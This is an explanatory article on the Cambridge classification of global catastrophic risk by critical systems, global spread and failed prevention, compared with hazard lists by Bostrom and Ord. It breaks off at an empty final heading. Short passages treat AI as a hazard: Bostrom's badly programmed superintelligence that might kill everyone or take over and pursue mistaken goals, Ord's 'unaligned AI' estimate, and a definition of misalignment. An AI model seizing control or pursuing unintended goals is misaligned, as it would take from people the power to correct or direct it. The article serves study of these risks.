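# The Cambridge classification of global catastrophic risk by critical systems and vulnerabilities

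## Basic terms and the research groups involved

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of a catastrophic worldwide loss of human life and well-being. Most writers on the subject classify it by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers at and around the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) have proposed classifying it instead by which of the systems that keep people alive would fail, how that failure would spread, and why nobody would prevent it.

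Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, use the example of an asteroid some ten kilometres across. The impact devastates the region it hits, but the danger to everyone else comes from the dust, which blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin harvests. They divide this catastrophe into three parts: people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid, dust spreads worldwide, and the food system breaks down. They class the food system as a "critical system" because humanity could not survive in its current form without it.

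When people talk about the risk from an asteroid, they usually mean the asteroid itself, but "the risk" could equally refer to the lack of a way to deflect it, or to a food supply that depends on sunlight. The choice affects what gets funded. Deflection protects only against asteroids, while a way of producing food without sunlight would also help after a volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war, since either could darken the sky in much the same way.

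### Catastrophe, collapse and existential risk

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, roughly define "catastrophic" as the death of 10% or more of the people alive, which today would mean over 800 million. They offer this figure to help readers imagine the scale, not as a strict test. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations (UN) disaster-reduction office, found a range of other thresholds. The lowest was ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses, from a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The highest was the death of a quarter of humanity, which Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed in 2022.

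The choice among these thresholds changes which events count as global catastrophes. The 1918 influenza killed at most about 100 million people, or 5.4% of the world's population at the time, which is ten times the 2008 threshold of ten million deaths but well short of 10%. Covid-19 has about 7 million recorded deaths and passes the 2008 threshold only on higher estimates, which reach about 20 million. The only events in human history that meet the 10% threshold are the Black Death and, perhaps, a much-contested population crash after the eruption of Mount Toba in Indonesia. Kemp and colleagues chose 25% to set apart unprecedented catastrophes. Sundaram and Mani call the 10% figure arbitrary, and there are too few past cases to provide much evidence for a better one.

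The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" and, in a 2002 paper, applied it to outcomes that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. The second half of the definition is harder to apply because it does not require anyone to die. A world under a permanent global tyranny might qualify, for example, so somebody has to judge which losses are as bad as extinction. Arnscheidt and colleagues mostly avoid the term for that reason. Where they do use it, they define it more broadly than Bostrom, to include any catastrophe that people judge to be of similar magnitude to human extinction.

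They suggest a more practical test for societal collapse. The global system collapses if it rapidly changes into a state in which it can no longer provide for most people's material subsistence. People would die on a vast scale if present arrangements failed with nothing to replace them, but the definition doesn't imply that those arrangements are good. Whether the survivors could rebuild is an open question.

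These terms are nested. If crop failures after the asteroid impact kill one person in eight over several years and farming then recovers, the event is a global catastrophe but not a collapse or an existential catastrophe. If power, trade and fertiliser production fail too, so that the system can no longer feed most people, it is also a collapse. In Bostrom's sense, a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if society never recovers. Extinction is the most extreme existential catastrophe.

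Usage varies slightly, even at Cambridge. Sundaram and Mani first describe existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, which is the common view. Later in the same review, they adopt a working definition that limits global catastrophic risks to less severe, recoverable ones, so the two categories no longer overlap.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

None of these definitions depends on how the harm comes about. To describe this, the Cambridge literature borrowed vocabulary from disaster studies, the field concerned with earthquakes, floods, droughts and similar events. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, by Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018, reprinted 2024), did the most to introduce this vocabulary, and explains it using the example of an earthquake.

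The hazard is the event or process that starts the harm, such as the shaking of the ground in an earthquake. Vulnerability is whatever makes the affected system liable to break under the hazard, including buildings that fall down and a government that cannot organise a rescue. Liu and colleagues sum up the difference by calling a hazard "what kills us" and a vulnerability "how we die". Exposure means contact between the hazard and the system. A badly built city far from any fault line is vulnerable to earthquakes but not exposed to them. Better construction would make a city on a fault line less vulnerable without reducing its exposure. A disaster occurs only when hazard, vulnerability and exposure coincide.

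In the asteroid example, the hazard is the asteroid itself, and the vulnerability is the dependence of nearly all food production on sunlight. The analogy with earthquakes works less well for exposure, because the dust reaches everybody and no one can move out of the danger zone. Arnscheidt and colleagues noticed the same difficulty with epidemics. An outbreak in one city exposes only that city until the air-traffic network carries it everywhere, so the network could count as either exposure or a weakness of the system. They count it as vulnerability, which they define as the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard produces. Liu and colleagues keep exposure as a separate item.

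Vulnerability was central to disaster research long before anyone applied the concept to the end of civilisation. The standard reference, which Liu and colleagues cite, is *At Risk* by Blaikie, Cannon and colleagues, first published in 1994. It argues that extreme natural events become disasters only when they reach vulnerable people. On this view, the phrase "natural disaster" is ideological, and a summary of *At Risk* puts this somewhat more strongly.

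In the second edition, *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk* by Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues compares landslides in the wealthy canyons of Los Angeles with landslides in the hillside slums of Rio de Janeiro. Heavy rain can wash away houses in both places. The Californian executive lives on the slope for the view, has insurance and can find somewhere else to stay. The slum dweller lives there to be near work and may lose home, tools and savings in one night. The outcomes differ because of money, land ownership and access to credit.

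Wisner and colleagues also made a statistical argument. Researchers broadly agreed that earthquakes, eruptions, floods and cyclones had not become more frequent in recent decades, yet the number of great disasters had risen steeply in the second half of the twentieth century. If the hazards were constant, the increase had to come from changes in society, including population growth. Better reporting could explain some of the rise, but Wisner and colleagues thought the number had risen too fast for reporting to explain all of it. The inference is reasonable but rests on weak data, as they knew. For example, counts of deaths from the Northridge earthquake in California ranged from 33 to more than 150, depending on who decided what counted as an earthquake death.

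The division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability took shape gradually. Wisner and colleagues used a formula with only two factors, hazard and vulnerability, and accounted for exposure through the number of people present when the hazard strikes. A chapter by Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues (2012) for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, *Determinants of risk: exposure and vulnerability*, named exposure separately. Governments meeting in Sendai, Japan, then agreed on a fifteen-year plan for reducing disaster losses, the UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2015). Its first priority is to understand disaster risk in all its dimensions, which in PreventionWeb's summary are vulnerability, capacity, exposure, the characteristics of the hazard and the environment. One finding in the framework depends on the distinction between exposure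 and vulnerability. Losses kept rising even where protection improved, because the exposure of people and property worldwide had grown faster than their vulnerability had fallen.

Avin and colleagues modelled their treatment of failed prevention on the Sendai Framework, but objected that it dealt with natural rather than technological disasters. That objection is a little unfair, since the framework expressly covers man-made hazards and technological risks. They made a stronger point in saying that much ordinary disaster policy, such as compensation or rebuilding to a better standard, is of little use when there is hardly any time to react and no second chance.

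The meaning of vulnerability also changed when the term moved from research on floods to research on global catastrophe. *At Risk* describes vulnerability as a property of particular people that varies with class, gender, age or immigration status, while Arnscheidt and colleagues describe it as a property of a system, ultimately the global one. Researchers using the older sense can draw on a long record of comparable events, such as the same storm harming one town more than another. They can't make such comparisons for the global system because there is only one.

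### Complex adaptive systems

Arnscheidt and colleagues define that system as the worldwide network of economic, social, political and cultural relations, together with the people in it and the materials they extract and move. They treat it as a complex adaptive system, meaning one in which large-scale patterns arise from many local interactions and from selection among the parts, without anyone having to plan the whole. For example, farmers, shippers and grain traders each respond to local prices and weather, and their decisions together produce a global pattern of who grows what for whom. Ecosystems and economies are also complex adaptive systems. A complex system differs from one that is only complicated, such as a jet engine. The engine has many parts and few people understand it, but an engineer who knows the parts and how they connect can largely predict what it will do. Knowing every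 farm and ship would not make the food system as predictable, because its parts adapt to one another as conditions change. In a complex system, small disturbances can have large effects, large ones can have small effects, and a failure in one place can cause failures elsewhere.

If this description is right, it explains why a list of hazards is not enough. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the global system mediates almost all global catastrophic risk, including risk from hazards that originate outside it, such as the asteroid. They allow a few exceptions. One is the collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical event discussed by physicists that would change the local laws of physics. Reforming the food supply would not protect against it. Liu and colleagues make the same exception for hazards so large that vulnerability hardly matters. The system-centred and hazard-centred views differ largely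 on how many of the hazards worth worrying about are exceptions of this kind.

### The groups and the authors

CSER is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies threats to humanity as a whole, including biotechnology, climate change, nuclear war and AI. CSER's *Global systemic risk* objects that researchers usually study these threats separately, although the threats interact and slow stresses can wear down the world's resilience to all of them.

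The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom was based, was the best-known centre for a more philosophical approach until it closed in 2024. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they would affect and how severely. Institute researchers also wrote about particular hazards, superintelligent AI, and the layers of defence between a hazard and extinction.

The relevant organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area are mainly concerned with misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and, more recently, safety researchers at AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Liu and colleagues observed in 2018 that, with some exceptions, debates about AI risk across the field, including at Oxford, treated aligning a superintelligence's values with humanity's as the core problem.

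Where researchers work is only a rough guide to their opinions, as the authorship of the three main system-centred papers shows. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* was largely CSER's work. All six authors gave the centre as their affiliation, including the astronomer Martin Rees and the conservation biologist William Sutherland. SJ Beard and Tom Hobson included the paper in a 2024 anthology, where an introductory note credits it with providing a framework for much of the centre's research.

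Liu, Lauta and Maas were legal scholars in Copenhagen, which helps explain why their categories of vulnerability borrow from legal distinctions between omission, negligence and intention. Their link with Cambridge was the 2016 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, where they presented their paper. CSER lists *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* among the papers from the same conference. Liu and colleagues called that paper's classification elegant but left comparing it with their own for another time.

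The 2025 paper by Arnscheidt and colleagues has twelve authors, nine of them at CSER, including Beard, Hobson, Sundaram and Mani. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then at another Cambridge centre, is the only one who also co-wrote the 2018 classification. Anders Sandberg had moved from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm.

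## Classification by hazard

Most lists of global catastrophic risks have one entry for each thing that could start a catastrophe, such as an asteroid, an engineered virus or a hostile AI system. Researchers at Oxford developed such lists into a method for comparing dangers and eventually gave each entry a probability. Nick Bostrom did much of the groundwork, though his own classifications sort catastrophes first by how much they destroy and then by cause.

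### Bostrom's grids and classes

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) began by classifying risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would suffer, which can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Terminal harms include some that are not fatal, such as a life sentence in prison for an individual.

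Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) extended the scope axis beyond "global" to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations. It replaced the intensity axis with severity, which ranges from imperceptible (the loss of one hair) through endurable to crushing. In this scheme, an existential risk is at least crushing and pan-generational.

The longer axis reflects Bostrom's view that the main loss in an extinction is the future lives it prevents. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10<sup>16</sup> people could live lives of normal length. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save the equivalent of 100 million lives. On these assumptions, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity and lets the rest recover is far less bad than one that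 kills everyone, so it makes sense to focus most on hazards that could kill the last 1%. People who give less weight to future generations have less reason to distinguish so sharply between the two catastrophes.

The grid puts all existential risks in one cell, so Bostrom needed another way to distinguish them. His 2002 paper has four classes, which depend on whether humanity loses its prospects before or after reaching "posthumanity", a far more advanced stage of development. His 2013 paper replaces posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

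| 2002 class | What happens | An example from Bostrom | Nearest 2013 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster | Nuclear war | Human extinction |
| Crunch | Humanity survives but never reaches posthumanity | Survivors of a collapse lack the resources to rebuild | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | Humanity reaches posthumanity, but only a narrow and mostly undesirable form of it | A repressive world government | Flawed realisation |
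| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value | Evolutionary competition erodes core values | Flawed realisation or subsequent ruination |

These are classes of outcome, so the same hazard can fall under more than one. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) under bangs, because it might kill everyone, and again under shrieks, because it might take over and pursue mistaken goals. A nuclear war would be a bang if nobody lived through it and a crunch if the survivors never rebuilt.

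Hazards appear at the next level down, where Bostrom ranked eleven kinds of bang by rough likelihood, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and asteroids tenth. He also described a "direct" way to estimate humanity's chances: give each specific failure a probability, add these up and subtract the sum from one. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of failure below 25%, a view he based partly on general arguments, such as what the absence of visible alien civilisations might imply about humanity's prospects.

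### One chapter for each hazard

*Global catastrophic risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), a book of 22 chapters by 25 authors, is arranged by hazard. According to a review by Baum (2009), it opens with chapters on background and method, followed by thirteen chapters that each cover one risk. Three cover natural risks: super-eruptions, impacts by comets and asteroids, and radiation from the Sun and more distant stars. Five cover unintended consequences: climate change, pandemics, AI, physics experiments and social collapse. The last five cover hostile acts or their likely instruments: nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarian government.

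The editors admitted that the boundaries between these three groups are fuzzy, since people can reduce some natural risks and a disaster can combine intended and unintended acts. Social collapse fits particularly awkwardly. Its chapter considers how a collapse might amplify a small catastrophe, which could happen after almost any of the other hazards, but giving it a separate chapter makes it look like an alternative to them. Although the book is organised by hazard, it contains some systems thinking, including a chapter by the risk analyst Yacov Haimes, who argued that numerical measures of risk can hide important complexities.

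Still, the book brought together subjects that research communities had studied in isolation. Baum argued that people must study these risks together to judge which is most pressing. Doing so also reveals problems the risks share, such as how to regulate a technology that is both dangerous and very useful.

### Ord's table of probabilities

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Aird (2020) collected most of these figures in a database, along with many other estimates, including the medians for extinction risk from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. In the table below, "anthropogenic" means caused by people, and a dash means the database has no comparable survey figure.

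| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 1 in 50 |
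| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | – |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | – |
| Total | 1 in 6 | about 1 in 5 |

Ord's separate figures add up to 19%. This slightly overstates the total risk because it double-counts futures in which two of the catastrophes would have happened. Treating the causes as independent gives just under 18%, close to Ord's one in six. Almost all of the risk comes from four categories: AI, engineered pandemics, and the "other" and "unforeseen" human causes. Ord also assumed that people will take the danger seriously and act on it, and thought the total would be about twice as high if they didn't.

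The figures rest on very different kinds of evidence. The argument about natural hazards is close to a calculation. Ord explained it to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of ending the species in each century, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, or about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower than 1% per century. At one in 2,000 per century, the chance of surviving this long would be about 37%, and at one in 10,000, about 82%. Humanity's survival is compatible with both rates, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

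The argument also has a weakness, which Bostrom had pointed out in 2002. People can only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived, however rare such planets are, so a record of survival may be poor evidence of safety.

AI has no record of this kind. Ord put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at about 20%. Multiplying the two gives the one in ten in the table. The calculation shows where someone might disagree, but both inputs are judgements.

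Ord asked readers to treat the figures as correct only to the nearest order of magnitude, and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird found even this surprisingly precise, and the rival estimates in the database support that reaction. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had given almost the same figure for asteroids as Ord, but their estimate was more than 300 times lower than his for supervolcanoes and 20 times lower for nuclear war. For engineered pandemics, James Fodor replied to Ord with a figure of 0.0002%, more than 10,000 times lower. Fodor was estimating only extinction, while Ord included permanent collapse and permanent dystopia, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap. Fodor also warned against taking the number very seriously. Agreement between estimates isn't strong evidence either,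 since many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures.

The lists also change with the technologies people worry about. Nanotechnology ranked first on Bostrom's list in 2002. The 2008 survey gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction, the same as superintelligent AI. By 2020 Ord had put nanotechnology under "other anthropogenic risks", a category with a combined risk of one in 50 that also included dystopias, hostile aliens and microbes brought back from other planets.

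In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, Ord returned to four of the entries. He judged that climate risk had fallen, because emissions were no longer following the worst path and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms control. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes, some raising the risk and others lowering it. He gave no new numbers, saying that none of the old ones had changed very much. The table is therefore still a judgement from 2020, and the AI row is probably the most out of date.

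### The case for separating hazards

Very few processes could kill everyone. *What could go wrong?*, a review of catastrophe lists, includes a 2025 study in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most catastrophes would leave survivors somewhere. Australia might still be fairly habitable after a super-eruption. Writers who ask which hazards could overcome such refuges tend to produce similar short lists. In 2023, Sepasspour reviewed 31 books and 7 reports and found that eight hazards came up most often: AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and super-eruptions.

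Without this filter, lists grow very long. Tähtinen and colleagues tried in 2024 to catalogue every crisis that a society might face, using 1,714 documents and 54 interviews. They listed 153, from nuclear accidents to a lack of broadband. All may deserve attention, but a government with limited money would struggle to decide where to begin.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's study only partly supports the hazard-centred view. Because a single event rarely reaches everyone, he thought extinction was more likely to come through cascading failures of power and food supplies, which would leave survivors less able to withstand the next catastrophe.

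Ord's two rows for pandemics give a better argument for separating hazards. Engineered and natural viruses would affect the same human bodies, airports and hospitals, yet Ord rated the engineered one over 300 times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and favours killing the host only when that helps them spread, whereas a weapons programme or an apocalyptic cult could aim to kill as many people as possible. Fodor's estimate shows that the size of the difference is open to dispute, but the reason for expecting one is sound and doesn't depend on any difference in vulnerability.

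Different hazards also call for different experts. An expert on asteroid orbits has no special insight into virus design, so separate estimates let each group work on what it knows while others compare the results. A list of hazards can also show which ones are neglected. *What could go wrong?* reports that Boyd and Wilson searched United Nations documents for existential threats by name. Nuclear war accounted for 69% of the explicit mentions, while AI, synthetic biology and super-eruptions received little or no attention.

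A list of hazards can lead to remedies that do not depend on the hazard. Aird compared Ord's table with the problems that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, recommended people work on. If Ord was roughly right, unforeseen human causes posed about 33 times as much existential risk as nuclear war. Nobody can design a specific defence against a hazard that nobody has thought of, so Aird suggested putting more effort into broad measures, such as better decision-making in institutions.

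### Whether the lists confuse hazard with risk

Liu and colleagues objected that research on existential risk had mostly looked for separate events, each severe enough to cause an existential catastrophe directly and fairly quickly. They called such an event an "existential hazard". It is sufficient for a catastrophe of this kind but not necessary, because several lesser failures might together cause one. If so, blocking one direct path might barely reduce the overall danger, and an easy technical fix could give politicians an excuse to do nothing more. They also noted that Bostrom's grid does not show the source or complexity of the risks in its existential cell.

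Arnscheidt and colleagues argued that early work on global catastrophe often used "risk" to mean "hazard". They prefer "risk" in the singular because the plural suggests a collection of separate things that people could count and remove one by one. In the singular, risk is the overall chance of catastrophe, to which hazards and vulnerabilities both contribute.

Ord's table is only partly open to this criticism. Its figure of one in 1,000 for nuclear war is the chance that such a war destroys humanity's long-term future, not the chance that one breaks out. Ord kept it low partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction. Each figure therefore includes vulnerability, since it is in effect the probability of the hazard multiplied by the probability that humanity fails to withstand it. But the table gives only the product, so a reader can't tell whether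 fewer warheads or larger food reserves would do more to reduce the nuclear figure.

Ord's reasoning often separates the hazard from society's ability to cope with it. In the 2024 talk, the prospect of larger arsenals concerns the hazard, while the weak performance of health agencies during Covid-19 and the record speed of vaccine development concern the ability to cope. In *The Precipice*, Ord did not classify "natural" pandemics as a natural risk, because modern travel and medicine have changed how diseases spread.

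Catastrophes with several causes are harder to fit into a list. Aird could not tell which kinds of AI failure the "unaligned AI" row was meant to cover. One candidate was an AI system that did its job as intended but destabilised nuclear strategy. If a war followed, the catastrophe could belong in the AI row or the nuclear row, but not both if the rows are to add up. Ord dealt with some of these connections separately by treating great-power war as a "risk factor", a condition that raises the danger from many hazards. The table also does not show whether hazards in different rows share a weakness, such as a fragile food supply, that would make their risks rise or fall together.

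The criticism fits Bostrom's 2002 typology much less well. Whimpers are gradual by definition. Crunches include a world order that stops all progress and a failure to overcome technical obstacles, neither of which needs a sudden disaster. Bostrom's example of resource depletion describes a vulnerability, though he doesn't call it one. Some other cataclysm destroys modern technology, and the survivors can't rebuild because earlier generations have used up the easily extracted coal, oil and ores.

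Bostrom also considered the loss of biodiversity, the build-up of air pollution and a gradual decline in human fertility as possible causes of extinction, but left them out because he thought them too unlikely. He warned of a "good-story bias" that leads people to overrate dramatic scenarios and underrate boring ones. But his example of a boring scenario was humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, nearly the opposite of what Liu and colleagues meant by "boring".

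Bostrom's 2002 paper allowed for slow and interacting failures but gave them little weight. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs and advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking unless technological and economic development slowed substantially. He took one kind of whimper seriously, but whimpers can only happen to a posthuman civilisation. The definitions also left out the extinction of present-day humanity through several centuries of decline, which would be too gradual for a bang, too early for a whimper, and not a crunch because a crunch requires survivors.

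The 2013 version closed this gap, because its extinction class does not require extinction to be sudden. In the same paper, Bostrom observed that most discussion of existential risk had neglected the three classes other than extinction. Liu and colleagues made a similar point five years later. Bostrom added that any plausible scenario of permanent collapse needs to explain why civilisation would not recover. That explanation would have to describe the fuel, skills and institutions that the survivors still had, which a list of hazards does not include.

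## Classification by critical system, spread and failed prevention

Avin and colleagues tried to record the weaknesses that different hazards have in common, which a list of hazards does not show. They broke every catastrophe down into critical systems, global spread and failed prevention, as in their asteroid example. A scenario can have several entries under each heading. Two catastrophes with unrelated causes may share most of their entries, in which case a remedy for one might also work for the other.

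Most earlier research had traced a causal path from one event to mass death, which a single discipline can often do. Tracing an eruption's effects on the atmosphere, harvests and the grain trade takes several disciplines, and in 2018 Avin's group knew of no method for combining their findings.

### Critical systems

Avin and colleagues define a critical system as any system or process whose disturbance beyond a certain limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The phrase "in its current form" makes the definition much broader. The power supply counts, for example, because today's eight billion people could not go on living as they do without electricity, even though humans lived without it for nearly all of their history.

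The classification has seven groups of critical systems, ordered from lower to higher level: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. The physical group covers the stable conditions that life needs, and the biogeochemical group includes the cycles that move water, carbon and sulphur around the planet. The next three groups concern living bodies, from cells to organs to the whole organism. Ecological systems link species to one another. Sociotechnological systems, such as food supply, health care and utilities, combine people with the technology they have built.

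Higher-level systems depend on lower-level ones. A hospital needs doctors, whose bodies need working organs, which need working cells, which need a tolerable temperature. A failure at a lower level is therefore more directly lethal. If human cells stopped working, nobody would survive, whereas some people could probably live through the end of large-scale farming. Higher-level systems keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks. Their failure can also have effects worse than the original disruption, for example if a long loss of water and electricity leads to social unrest.

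The ordering does not show that dependence also runs the other way. Most people's cells and organs now depend on farms, fertiliser and lorries. If the food system failed, people would die of organ failure, so these deaths would involve systems near both ends of the hierarchy.

The idea of a limit comes from research on "planetary boundaries". In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for several processes that keep the Earth's environment stable, and called the range within those limits a safe operating space for humanity. Many of these processes reappear in the biogeochemical group. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh had already linked planetary boundaries to global catastrophe in 2014. According to Sundaram and Mani, Baum and Handoh defined a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state.

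Avin and colleagues extended the idea to bodies and societies, and hoped that specialists would eventually set safe limits for every critical system. Such limits are much harder to set for a society than for an ocean. Chemists can measure the acidity of seawater, but no instrument can measure how many more days a country could go without electricity before public order broke down. Until someone sets these limits, the classification can identify systems whose failure would matter, but not how close they are to failing.

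The systems also overlap, as the paper acknowledges. Ocean acidity affects marine ecosystems and, through them, people, but it is hard to separate from the water, carbon and sulphur cycles. A single process, such as a rise in carbon dioxide, could therefore register as damage to several critical systems. Anyone who compares catastrophes by counting the systems they affect could easily count the same damage twice.

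Past collapses might reveal further critical systems and the links between them. The paper gives the example of Easter Island. In the account it cites, the islanders cut down palms to make canoes, the loss of the trees damaged the ecosystem, and the food supply failed. Archaeologists dispute whether the island's society collapsed this way, but the example still illustrates the kind of link a historian could look for, in which damage to an ecological system brings down a sociotechnological one.

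### How a failure spreads

A harvest can fail across a region without threatening humanity, because other regions still have food. A regional failure becomes a global catastrophe only if something spreads it to most of the world's people. Avin and colleagues call this a global spread mechanism and distinguish three kinds: natural global-scale processes, anthropogenic networks and replicators.

Harm can spread through natural processes without human involvement. Some astronomical events are large enough to affect the whole planet directly, and air and water can carry dust or toxins far from their source. Harm can also spread through anthropogenic networks, such as air travel and digital communications. A cyber attack could very quickly shut down health and security systems, and disrupt mines and power plants that other industries depend on.

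Replicators make copies of themselves or get people to copy them. A bacterium is a biological replicator, a computer worm is a digital one, and an ideology or a viral video is a cultural one. Replication matters because it removes a natural limit on spread. Dust thins out as it travels, but a virus can be as plentiful in its thousandth host as in its first.

The mechanisms are most dangerous in combination. A virus that infects several species of fish would spread much faster if ocean currents carried it. Aeroplanes can carry a human pathogen, or a mosquito infected with one. In both cases, the replicator maintains its numbers by reproducing, while the current or aeroplane carries it farther.

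Considering how a threat spreads separately from which system it causes to fail can suggest further remedies. Restricting air travel, for instance, would slow a new infection whether it attacked the lungs or the liver, but would do nothing about dust in the upper atmosphere, even if the dust killed as many people.

Information is a less straightforward case, because what spreads is the ability to start a catastrophe. Online forums and cheaper equipment have spread the knowledge needed for do-it-yourself biology, so an amateur might one day release a home-made pathogen, by accident or on purpose. Avin and colleagues also mention geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, which one party might attempt without the consent of others. A home-made pathogen would still need bodies and aeroplanes to reach everyone. Using "spread" for both the knowledge and the pathogen groups the events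 that lead up to a disaster with those that follow it, and a policy against one may not help with the other.

### Failures of prevention

The third part of the classification covers human failures to prevent a catastrophe or limit its effects. They occur at four levels: individual, interpersonal, institutional and beyond-institutional. Short-term thinking, for example, can lead individuals and institutions to neglect a danger. Unresolved political conflicts and rival ideas of justice make it harder for governments to cooperate or agree on who should pay. These levels describe who fails, whereas Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues at Oxford later sorted defences by the stage at which they act. Liu and colleagues divide some of the same failures among four kinds of vulnerability.

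The main example is the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which followed an earthquake and tsunami. Avin and colleagues trace part of the failure to the nuclear industry's regulators, who were also responsible for promoting nuclear technology. People moved back and forth between the industry and its regulators, and groupthink made the problem worse. The result was regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

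Prevention failed at several levels at Fukushima. Groupthink arises between colleagues, while a regulator with two conflicting jobs is an institutional problem. Better training for individual inspectors would have done little about either. Fukushima was also a "natech" disaster, in which a natural hazard sets off a technological accident, and it shows why a classification needs to cover nature and technology together.

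The accident was local, as the paper says, so it illustrates failed prevention but not global spread. The paper also describes the regulatory arrangement as "destined" to produce conflicts of interest and regulatory capture. That claim is easier to make after an accident, and one case cannot show how often similar arrangements end in disaster.

Experience with past disasters may also be less useful for new technologies. In 2018, the World Health Organization and a large body of research already addressed natural pandemics, but institutions for dealing with catastrophic risks from emerging technologies were only beginning to form.

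### An asteroid and two pandemics

In the asteroid example, several critical systems fail in turn. The loss of sunlight disturbs a physical system, then ecosystems and the food supply fail, and finally people's bodies fail. The spread mechanism is natural because the atmosphere carries the dust.

In Sundaram and Mani's account, the catastrophe depends on all three parts of the example, so removing any one would prevent it. Nobody has a practical way to clear dust from the whole atmosphere, so the remaining options are deflection and securing the food supply.

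People may lack a means of deflecting an asteroid because politicians put off the expense, given how unlikely an impact was during their time in office, or because governments failed to agree on who should pay. Each cause would need a different remedy, and knowing only that the technology is missing is not enough to choose between them.

This kind of detail matters more in the paper's comparison of two pandemics. One begins when a pathogen accidentally escapes from a research laboratory, and the other begins because a government has spent too little on monitoring animal disease.

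| | Asteroid impact | Pandemic from a laboratory release | Pandemic from poor veterinary surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical systems | Sunlight, ecosystems, food supply | Includes anatomical systems | The same |
| Global spread | Dust carried through the atmosphere | A biological replicator, helped by human networks, air and water | The same |
| Failed prevention | No means of deflection, and no adequate replacement for lost harvests | Poor skill or misjudged risk among staff; bad incentives or too few staff and resources; weak outside monitoring and enforcement | Too little investment in surveillance |

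The two pandemics have the same entries for critical systems and spread, so the same vaccines, hospital beds and travel limits might help with both. They differ only in how prevention failed, so each needs its own preventive measures, such as safety inspections for the laboratory and virus testing for the poultry farm.

After Covid-19 appeared, scientists and governments argued over whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory. Its origin made no difference to how hospitals treated patients, but it mattered a great deal to anyone trying to prevent the next pandemic.

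The entries do not record the order of events or how long each stage takes. Sundaram and Mani describe an earlier framework, published by Tonn and Stiefel in 2013, that does set out a sequence. In its main example, something destroys the world's oil resources. Food and health institutions collapse, and the population falls rapidly. The survivors lose their technology and separate into enclaves, where the last of them die because they cannot adapt and are vulnerable to natural disasters. A sequence like this shows when someone could still intervene, but it covers only one scenario. Each entry in Avin's classification fits many scenarios but gives less detail about them.

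### Eight scenarios and six remedies

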